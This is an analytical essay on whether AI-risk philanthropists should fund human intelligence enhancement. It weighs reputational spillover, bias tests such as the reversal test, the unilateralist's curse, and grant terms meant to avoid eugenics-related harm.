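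Benson-Tilsen also hopes that a credible plan for enhancement would weaken the case for AGI by offering another way to cure diseases and create wealth. The plan could have this effect before any enhanced child grew up, but he expects the effect to be small. A reader of *New cause area* was even more doubtful, since companies expect AGI to be cheaper than brilliant people and to arrive much sooner.

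The commenter who counted people with IQs above 145 raised the hardest objection. Almost none of those millions are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even though the warnings are now well known. Intelligence may therefore do little to improve strategic judgement, and enhancement might just give more power to people whose judgement is poor. The commenter said their own view now probably depended mainly on this point. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through, but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable. He added that the world would also need better parenting and public discussion for the enhanced children to grow up in. This is sensible, but it means that funding biology alone would not be enough.

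A modest doubt about whether the grant would help or harm is enough to reverse the decision. If there is a one in five chance that it does as much harm as it was supposed to do good, B falls from 1.5 to 0.9, which is less than A. Neither donor should then make the grant, even if they could keep it secret for ever.

### Faster and less stigmatised routes

Drugs and thinking tools for adults largely avoid the wait, and their weak link with eugenics should make p₁ smaller. If p₁ were 2 per cent (another invented figure), a first mover's expected loss would be 0.1. B would then need to exceed only 1.1, compared with 1.75 for embryo research.

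A small gain could be worth having if it came immediately. A tool that made 1,000 safety researchers 2 per cent more productive would be like adding 20 researchers this year. But existing drugs may do almost nothing for a rested researcher. AI tools probably offer more, though companies trying to build AGI can use them too, so B could again be negative.

More powerful methods for adults may take as long as reprogenetics. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says he would consider dropping his own work to join a huge project on adult enhancement, but that without such a project these methods would probably take decades. Geneticists can learn from the natural variation among billions of people, whereas somebody testing a brain treatment might wait a year for one result from one volunteer. Researchers could use animals to test whether a treatment was safe, but would learn little about whether it made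 humans better at solving problems. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver anything to them.

The possible gain is still large. The overview by tsvibt gives an optimistic upper limit of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, for editing genes in adult brains. That is several times what embryo selection offers now, and adults, unlike embryos, could consent to the risk.

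Suppose a grant for adult enhancement research had the same B as embryo research, 1.5, but a p₁ of 5 per cent. The first mover's expected loss would be 0.25, and it should fund the adult research while still refusing the embryo research. However, Benson-Tilsen knows of no strong reason to think any adult method would work soon. If the adult research were only half as likely to succeed, B would fall to 0.75, and the donor should spend the money elsewhere even if the public did not object.

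## How can prudent caution be told from bias?

A donor who applies the expected-value rule has to guess most of its numbers. One who finds enhancement distasteful can guess a high risk of scandal and then feel justified in refusing. Outsiders can't see those guesses, but they can see how the donor treats other causes and can ask what would change the donor's mind. A prudent funder and a biased one might differ on both points even if they refuse the same grant.

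### Would less intelligence be better?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) try to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

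The reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen borrows for AI risk, applies to people who think that raising and lowering some quantity, such as average intelligence, would both do harm. They need to give a reason for thinking that today's level is the best one. If they have none, we should suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a government proposed adding an otherwise harmless chemical to tap water that would lower everyone's IQ by 3 points, in order to slow the development of dangerous AI. Hardly any AI-risk donor would pay for it. A donor who rejects enhancement because smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner therefore has to explain why the chemical would not make the world safer. Open Philanthropy has backed a fund that does the opposite by reducing exposure to lead, which harms children's brains. Removing lead also prevents other illnesses, but the grant is hard to reconcile with a belief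 that higher average intelligence is dangerous.

Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons for keeping human intelligence at its present level. Evolution may already have found the best level, but our ancestors didn't need algebra, and doctors can now deliver babies whose heads would once have been too large. Change may be costly, for instance because schools would need new curricula, but the benefits would outlast those one-time costs. Some people hold that we have no duty to create people with better lives, but people already alive would also gain from a more capable younger generation.

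Risk, the remaining reason, matters most to an AI-risk donor. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises may be good as well as bad, and that intelligence helps people protect themselves against threats such as pandemics. This reply was easier to accept in 2006, before clever people had built the systems that the donor fears. It is disputed whether more such people would reduce the total danger.

A second version, the double reversal test, is harder to answer. In it, poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Taking the therapy without any poison would have left people in the same position, so it is difficult to call the therapy harmful in one case and not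 in the other.

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge some limits themselves. The test weighs only consequences, so it cannot be used against someone who thinks that engineering a child without consent is wrong whatever the results. Michael Sandel may well pass it, because he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children.

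The test also becomes less reliable as the change gets larger, because a larger change is more likely to go past the best level. It therefore works better for the few IQ points that parents can buy now than for the 105 that tsvibt wants, though the larger gain is the more interesting case for a donor.

The test can expose a bias against cleverer people, but a donor who passes it may still avoid funding enhancement for fear of bad press. One way to look for status quo bias in the donor's own policy is to ask whether a foundation that had inherited a small embryo-research programme, and had already had the bad press, would keep it. If it would, but would never have started the programme, it may be giving too much weight to what is already in place.

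Good Ventures doesn't fit this pattern well, since in 2024 it withdrew from causes it was already funding. Its freeze on new causes fits better, though limited attention would explain that too.

### Does the funder accept equal trouble elsewhere?

A funder who worries about controversy should worry about it in every cause. Dustin Moskovitz has accepted a good deal of controversy. He continued his political giving despite fearing retribution, and said in 2024 that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things". He also knew that an association is hard to shed. A group that had received a 2019 grant for other work later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but he said the link had left the funders "largely reviled" in the city and that a public clarification had helped only a little.

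Moskovitz nevertheless dropped insect welfare, which surely angers fewer people than national politics. He weighed his own conviction as well as controversy, and he had little conviction about insects, so the decision need not be inconsistent.

So Good Ventures does not avoid controversy in general, and it paid for research on the genetics of education for years. But we can't learn much more from this test, because outsiders don't know how much conviction Moskovitz or Tuna has about enhancement. The stigma might also affect their conviction. People rarely spend months studying a question when one possible answer would embarrass them, so they may remain unconvinced because they have never looked. A funder could show that it had looked by publishing an investigation that found enhancement unpromising on its merits.

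Elon Musk's caution looks more selective. He doesn't usually avoid controversy, yet he stayed away from genetic optimisation because of "the Hitler problem". He may be right that a comparison with Hitler would do more damage than his other quarrels, but we can't tell from his behaviour alone.

### Does caution ease when the stigma does?

A funder that fears the eugenics label should be strict about choosing embryos for IQ and relaxed about work that nobody would call eugenics. The known grants follow stigma only loosely from one route to another, but there are also large differences within each route. Benson-Tilsen's call for projects, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, includes microfluidics (the handling of tiny amounts of liquid), general research on how brains work, and the ethics and governance of the field. He notes that many of the projects are not specifically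 about raising intelligence. A better microfluidic chip is unlikely to cause a scandal, so a funder that believed in enhancement and feared only the label could pay for one today.

A funder that refuses even the chip may be reacting to the people who asked for the money. Habryka made a similar accusation against Good Ventures when he called its policy a blacklist, and Moskovitz did not entirely deny it. He said he had started with "a scalpel" but needed "broad strokes" because he could not tell, when making a grant, how he would later feel about the results.

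A shortage of staff time can be a good reason for a crude rule. Suppose one application in twenty will lead to serious trouble, and checking each one takes a week. A foundation short of time may do better to reject all twenty, although it then gives up whatever good the nineteen harmless ones would have done.

If a funder's caution does not match the stigma attached to different methods, it is losing harmless projects. This is evidence of bias only if the funder could easily have identified those projects, as it could with a drug trial at a university hospital. A close match also proves little, because the most stigmatised methods are among the slowest, and the funder may have avoided them for that reason.

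### What would change the funder's mind?

Caution about reputation rests on a prediction, so funders should revise it when the evidence changes. Good Ventures reconsidered digital minds in 2025 but has announced no similar change on enhancement, although a 2024 survey found Americans almost evenly split on screening embryos for intelligence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened its own funding round for enhancement in 2026. That round is only months old, however.

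Mother Jones wrote in April 2026 that the idea of superbabies was attracting "the same billionaires who bankrolled the AI revolution". Under the expected-value rule, a funder should worry less about a new grant if the association already exists. But a careful funder could also conclude that reporters are now watching the subject and will be quick to criticize the next donor. A prudent funder might react either way, so outsiders can't learn much from the reaction alone.

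Prudent caution could be told from bias more easily if the funder said in advance what would make it reconsider. It might name six months without hostile coverage after the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, or a decision by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine to accept polygenic screening. A funder that cites short timelines should be ready to reconsider if AI progress slows. According to Mother Jones, Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that AGI turns against humanity by 2050 at about 20 per cent, which is less than 1 per cent a year. A donor who came to share his forecast would have much more reason to fund enhancement.

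If no poll, precedent or delay would change a funder's mind, the funder probably has a moral objection and would do better to say so. But funders can reconsider in private, so a lack of announcements doesn't show that a funder is unresponsive.

### Blame for acting and for standing by

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to lesser harm caused by action. Bostrom and Ord, citing the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, say it may explain some findings on status quo bias. People also tend to blame others more for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. A donor whose embryo project goes wrong will have to answer questions about a particular company and an injured child, but if the donor refuses a project that would have prevented a catastrophe, probably nobody will ever know.

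This difference in blame is partly a good reason for caution, because people do judge acts more harshly than omissions, and a donor who needs their trust has to allow for it. Caution becomes bias when the donor assumes that refusing to fund something loses nothing. Good Ventures did not generally assume this, since it said it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. Moskovitz also had less chance than most donors to forget his omissions. He told Habryka that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do", and Habryka replied that acts of omission are real acts.

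Wording can also influence a decision. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 people would die. A foundation could test itself by describing the same refusal in two ways, first as preserving trust and then as giving up a chance to prevent disaster. If its staff decide differently, the wording has influenced them. If they refuse both times, their estimates may still be wrong.

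Donors can also be wrong about how many people disapprove. When people who doubt a taboo all keep quiet, each may mistake the others' silence for support for the taboo, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Even Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of reprogenetics, overestimated opposition to embryo screening in the United States.

People who spend their time among enthusiasts can also easily underestimate disapproval. Habryka said he would be very surprised if work on digital minds caused bad publicity, but another participant had described it to educated friends outside effective altruism, and they found it very strange that anyone would pay for it. A poll would help correct both overestimates and underestimates of disapproval, but it would not show the views of the few officials a funder most needs to persuade.

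### The price of managing appearances

Habryka thinks caution does damage beyond the loss of a few good grants. He argued that AI risk is too complicated for a funder to decide which conclusions people may reach, and that anyone who follows arguments honestly for a whole career will reach some that others shun. Researchers who expect to lose their funding over such conclusions have a reason to stop before reaching them.

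Moskovitz conceded some of this. He said that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, that he had not intended it, and that he would try to reduce it. A donor's admission is better evidence than a former grantee's complaint, but Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's account of how people felt and was not talking about enhancement.

On enhancement, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* says that academics face pressure to avoid unnecessary controversy and there is little discussion of how to reach powerful reprogenetics. It also blames the difficulty of the science and restrictions on funding for embryo research. The paper is a fundraising appeal, so even an advocate sees fear of controversy as only part of the explanation.

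Embarrassing ideas sometimes become ordinary. One effective altruist pointed out that early work on wild animal suffering was a risk to the movement's image but led to an organisation that outsiders now see as a normal scientific research group. A funder who avoided the subject because it was odd would have missed this opportunity. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, though, and nobody keeps a list of the odd ideas that failed.

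Habryka also told Moskovitz that he had shown himself vulnerable to reputational threats and would probably have a more unpleasant life as a result. Critics who see a donor drop one cause under pressure have a reason to target the next. Habryka observed that the world tolerates billionaires who buy yachts, and thought it could also tolerate billionaires who make grants they do not defend. The comparison is a little weak, because people who buy yachts do not claim to be helping humanity. But he has a point about pressure, as opponents were still mocking effective altruists over shrimp two years after Good Ventures gave up the cause.

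A less hostile critic, who did not mind some political manoeuvring, thought Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people despite its great efforts to avoid bad publicity. The critic blamed this partly on its seeming evasive about how far one billionaire limited its choices. The critic offered no survey evidence, and some of the hostility would presumably have existed anyway.

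Worrying about what critics might say is different from trying to live up to one's own standards. The worry has no natural end, because a donor can always imagine another critic. Moskovitz said he was only trying to "get back into integrity" with his own values. If so, Habryka's complaint about managing appearances leaves out part of Moskovitz's motive.

### The case for respecting the taboo

Donors may reasonably decline to pay for a project they cannot vouch for, even if it would probably do good. The Berkeley Genomics Project's 2025 conference shows how little a donor may know beforehand. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that, according to several participants, the guests included a blogger known as Cremieux Recueil, whom it calls a race science enthusiast. Benson-Tilsen could not confirm or deny this, and the conference rules barred people from revealing who had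 attended. A donor who had paid for the meeting so that scientists could talk to investors might have learned about this guest from a reporter. Refusing that risk does not in itself show bias, even though some donors would accept it.

A taboo can also preserve a lesson that people would struggle to work out themselves. A donor in 1910 who reasoned carefully from what eminent scientists said might well have paid for the Eugenics Record Office, as Mary Harriman did. A donor who followed a simple rule against helping rich people influence who is born would have done better. AI-risk donors also have clever advisers and believe that the stakes are enormous, so they have some reason to distrust an argument for breaking that rule.

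Prudent caution is hard to tell from bias because people can go on obeying a taboo after its reasons no longer apply. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution, which gave us a taste for sugar that was useful when food was scarce but is unhealthy now. The taboo on eugenics owes much of its force to compulsory sterilisation and Nazi crimes. A donor can ask which features made those programmes wrong and whether a new project shares them. A drug for consenting adults does not share them, while a subsidy only for parents who select for intelligence comes closer to doing so.

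Defenders of the taboo can reply that if it reflects knowledge nobody can fully put into words, failing to name the dangerous feature does not prove there is none. This is true, but the same argument would protect any taboo, including the one most Americans once had about IVF. It supports starting with small, reversible grants, but only weakly supports refusing forever.

Caution makes most sense when the damage would be hard to undo. A funder can make a postponed grant next year but cannot undo a scandal. Human genetics needed a decade or more to recover from its link with eugenics. If powerful AI is ten years away, AI safety would not have time to recover from a similar setback. If it is forty years away, the field would have time to recover, and enhanced children would have time to grow up. The risk of lasting damage therefore matters most to donors who expect powerful AI soon, and they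 had little to gain from enhancement anyway.

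## Can enhancement be funded without the cost falling on AI safety?

The safest arrangement for AI safety would be for donors who don't fund it to pay for enhancement. A scandal over embryo research then couldn't embarrass AI-safety grantees through a shared donor.

Private money of this kind already exists. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that wants to edit embryos, has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025), roughly ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to spend on its enhancement round. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) also names Altman as a backer, and The Independent put his photograph in its story. A reader who does not distinguish between people who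 build AI and people who worry about it would see AI money behind genetically engineered babies, so AI safety could suffer a little from the investment even though no AI-risk funder made it.

A separate donor with the right motive is also hard to find. The urgent case for enhancement comes from AI risk, so the people it persuades often give to AI safety already. Someone who just wants healthier children would choose different projects. If an AI-risk funder recruits the donor and helps pick the grants, a reporter can fairly call the two partners.

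Oliver Habryka saw this problem in Open Philanthropy's search for new donors. He thought its staff would consider Good Ventures' reputation whoever was paying, and that anyone with more than about $200 million to give should set up a separate organisation. Dustin Moskovitz hoped that more donors would make Open Philanthropy less dependent on him.

### Regranters, endowments and spin-offs

A regranter gives away another donor's money at its own discretion. With an endowment, the donor gives a legally independent body a large sum once and has no further say. The donor can then tell critics that somebody else chose the grants. Moskovitz once proposed this, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept it, and he came to agree.

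His main example was the blame he got in San Francisco over Chesa Boudin, the former district attorney, although he said his only link was the 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin.

Published grants show that Boudin's opponents had more reason to blame Moskovitz than his account suggests. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 for San Francisco Rising, a coalition of local groups, and wrote that this could help the city's "recently elected prosecutor", Boudin, carry out reforms. Good Ventures lists a second grant of the same size. Moskovitz may never have heard of such small grants, which would fit his complaint that he can't know everyone he funds.

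Cari Tuna also gave $350,000 of her own money to Real Justice PAC, a political committee that backs reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy records that the money went into an account for work outside California, but this did not stop observers from connecting her with San Francisco. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, lists a committee sponsored by Real Justice among Boudin's donors and describes Real Justice as founded by Tuna and Moskovitz.

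A funder can also spin off a whole programme, as Open Philanthropy did when it moved its criminal justice work to a new organisation, Just Impact. Fox News has since reported criticism of Coefficient Giving for its earlier grants in that field. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, partly blames Moskovitz for worsening conditions in cities and cites more than $207 million in grants. No spin-off could have satisfied these critics, because they object to money he did give. An enhancement programme that was independent from the start would probably fare better.

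Moskovitz's other example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation supported many of the same causes. Moskovitz did not control that money, but he said outsiders still saw him as another "adherent of SBF's worldview". Observers may not distinguish between donors in the same movement. A lawful grant for embryo research would presumably do less damage to other donors than Bankman-Fried's huge fraud did.

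Habryka agreed that an endowment would leave Good Ventures' reputation exposed, but thought that adding layers just to avoid association destroys trust. He favoured endowments because they would create truly independent funders. But an endowment could be the worst choice for a donor who mainly fears scandal, because the donor could no longer stop a reckless grant and would still take much of the blame for it.

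### A separate name for the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund separates enhancement from AI safety less completely. Its enhancement round has its own name, budget and expert judges, so an AI-safety group can truthfully say that it won its grant in a different competition. This helps if someone asks about the process, but not if they only ask who paid, because Jaan Tallinn funds both.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own announcement also weakens the separation. To explain why enhancement matters, the fund quotes the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that leading AI researchers and company heads signed. They were not endorsing enhancement, and some may dislike seeing the statement used to introduce it.

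The people who approve the fund's early grants may also send an application to a themed round even if the applicant did not ask for that. An AI-safety group worried about association with enhancement would want the right to refuse.

### Disease first, or safer methods first

Starting with inherited disease is appealing because about twice as many Americans approve of screening embryos for physical health as for intelligence. Much of the technology is the same, so the work could later help with enhancement. Research in general biology, such as better ways of handling cells, is even less likely to offend.

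But reporters already discuss disease prevention and enhancement together. Preventive says it wants to prevent disease, but the summary of Glazer and colleagues' article introducing it also mentioned start-ups hoping to raise IQ. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, also paired the two aims when it announced a discussion of the same news. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio's technology as a way to remove inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits.

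Disease is a real reason for a grant if the donor would fund the research even without any prospect of raising intelligence. Otherwise it is a cover story, and the donor's emails may one day reveal that. A donor with both aims can honestly state both, although this protects their reputation less than citing disease alone.

Another option is to fund only drugs, devices and software for adults. This avoids most of the link with eugenics, but the likely gains are small, and some of the more ambitious ideas are dangerous. For example, Benson-Tilsen is interested in returning adult brain cells to a more childlike state, but warns that this could damage existing mental structures and cause mental illness. If a volunteer lost her memory in a trial, that would cause a scandal too, though not one about eugenics. Software is safer, and he might consider software that helps groups think and communicate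 better.

### Keeping it quiet

Secrecy would protect AI safety only while it lasted. Suppose a hidden grant, if a reporter finds it, does three times as much damage as an open one. Hiding it is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, and a laboratory with staff, suppliers and rivals is hard to hide for years.

Preventive worked quietly for months before the Wall Street Journal exposed what it called a "secretive project". The Independent repeated the Journal's report that the company was considering tests in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Many readers therefore first heard of the company's plan to prevent inherited disease as a story about rich men avoiding the law.

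Secrecy is also unfair to the donor's other grantees, who can't prepare for a story they know nothing about. Moskovitz gives few reasons for his decisions, but this is different from secrecy because Good Ventures still publishes its grants.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

These arrangements leave open who should decide whether the field takes the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. Each slightly misjudges the value of acting, and the one who overestimates it most goes ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

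Suppose five AI-risk funders consider the same embryo grant. It would achieve 2 units of good but cost AI safety 3 units in lost trust, so its true value is −1. Each funder's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 unit. The chance that a given funder wrongly thinks the grant worthwhile, *p*, is then about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of *N* funders does so is

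P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

For five funders, this is 58 per cent. If the damage is spread evenly, each funder's AI-safety work loses 0.6 units, including the work of the four who may have said no.

A veto causes the opposite problem, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. The table gives the results under three rules for this grant and for a good one whose true value is +1:

| Rule for five funders | Harmful grant goes ahead | Good grant goes ahead |
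|---|---|---|
| Any funder may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote works best here, but funders can reduce the problem without communicating. Each can ask what the grant would be worth if every other funder had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone funder should act on any positive estimate, each of two funders should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should act only on an estimate above 1.

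### The case for several funders

The model assumes that all the funders want the same thing and make independent errors. But Tallinn and Moskovitz may value enhancement differently, in which case neither is necessarily mistaken. Funders who read the same essays and talk to the same advisers will make similar mistakes. One of them is then less likely to act alone, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

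Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their principle uncertain support, because mavericks started much of what we now call progress against the opposition of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission, arguing that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the risk of losing money or promotion, and that another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. The argument applies well to enhancement, since fear of being called eugenicists already holds funders back.

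Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions often make the curse harmless. A chemist can send a doubtful malaria drug to the next stage because later tests exist to catch its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with weak regulation. American law already bans using edited embryos to make babies, so a rash donor can't easily do that kind of harm. But no regulator protects the reputation that AI-safety groups share, so the curse is a better argument for caution about reputational spillover than about medical harm.

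Money is also concentrated. If the only donor able to fund a project is too cautious, nobody else can correct the mistake. Moskovitz said that having Good Ventures as sole funder caused problems, and he wanted others to share the work of defending controversial grants.

A participant in the same discussion doubted that effective altruism could have both more funders and better publicity, because new funders may care less about harming everyone else. Bankman-Fried's foundation had given money away quickly, some of it to projects that this person thought were bad and looked bad. Funders could ease this trade-off by sharing their estimates before making a controversial grant and taking objections seriously, while leaving the final decision to whoever is paying. They would lose the protection of a vote but still get some of the benefit of hearing others' objections.

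### How biologists agreed to wait

Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on how the research should proceed. Research resumed within a year under common rules.

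Enhancement funders would find this harder to copy. The microbiologists feared accidents, which careful laboratory practice can reduce, while funders also fear what hostile people will say. The microbiologists could also pause the research themselves, whereas a pause among AI-risk funders would not bind Preventive's investors. A short pause to agree on grant terms might still be worthwhile if it had an end date, because without one every funder could keep waiting for the others.

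### Terms a grantmaker could set

A funder of genetic work could refuse to pay for research that compares the intelligence of racial groups, and could forbid grantees to share data for that purpose. The rule would need careful wording, because a ban on every study that mentions ancestry would keep geneticists from making polygenic scores work for people of African and Asian ancestry, and the technology would serve mainly Europeans. Researchers could still lie on their applications, so the contract should let the funder inspect how grantees use data and recover its money if they break the rule.

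Disability and civil-rights representatives could help govern the programme. If they can only advise, critics may reasonably say they have no real influence. Letting each of them block any grant would bring back the problem with vetoes. As a compromise, a majority of them could send a grant back for public reconsideration. Some organisations will refuse to take part because they oppose the whole idea, and a funder shouldn't claim their approval merely because it invited them. Benson-Tilsen goes further than most advocates and thinks that an ambitious enhancement project that ignored such groups would betray society, and would probably fail for lack of talent and support.

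A funder can promise wide access more easily than it can deliver it. It can require grantees to publish their methods or license them cheaply, but it can't make IVF cheap. It could pay for treatment itself, but that costs far more than research. Any such subsidy should be neutral about which traits parents choose, as Benson-Tilsen's motivational firewall requires.

Publishing the reasons for a grant would help the funder's other grantees answer questions about it, and would show whether AI risk was the motive. A funder that shares Moskovitz's fear of giving critics more to attack could publish one full explanation with each grant and decline to argue about it afterwards. It should also warn its AI-safety grantees beforehand.

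Rules on partners and speakers would have prevented some past scandals. A funder could refuse to pay for an event that gives a platform to people who rank races by intelligence, and could ask to see the guest list. But if the rules cover everyone a grantee has worked with, they become the kind of blacklist Habryka complained about, and researchers will avoid each other out of fear. A rule that covers only what the grant pays for is fairer and easier to enforce.

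The best reason to adopt these terms is that they would prevent harm. They would do less to prevent bad publicity, since Mother Jones wrote critically about Benson-Tilsen's project even while reporting that he wants wide access. But they might persuade a sceptical senator's aide who reads more than the headline.

### What to call it

Advocates have good reasons to avoid some familiar words, and writers who want to explain the subject need more exact ones. "Designer babies" suggests that parents can order any child they like. Bloomberg used "superbabies" to describe the product of a company that had not made any. "Eugenics" doesn't specify whether anyone is forcing parents to choose.

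The term "reprogenetics" is fairly exact. Benson-Tilsen defines it as enabling parents to make genomic choices on behalf of their future children, which makes clear who chooses and for whom. But few people know the word, and a reader could support a grant for "reprogenetics research" without realising that it might help parents choose embryos for intelligence. The first sentence of a grant description should explain this.

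"Self-enhancement" suits genetic work much less well, because an embryo can't choose anything. Investors and parents would take the company name "Preventive" to mean that the purpose is to stop disease, so the name would mislead them if the company later offered parents cleverer children. A funder can test its wording by asking whether someone who had read only the grant's title would feel deceived after reading the full proposal. If so, the title may delay criticism, but critics will later be able to add dishonesty to their complaints.
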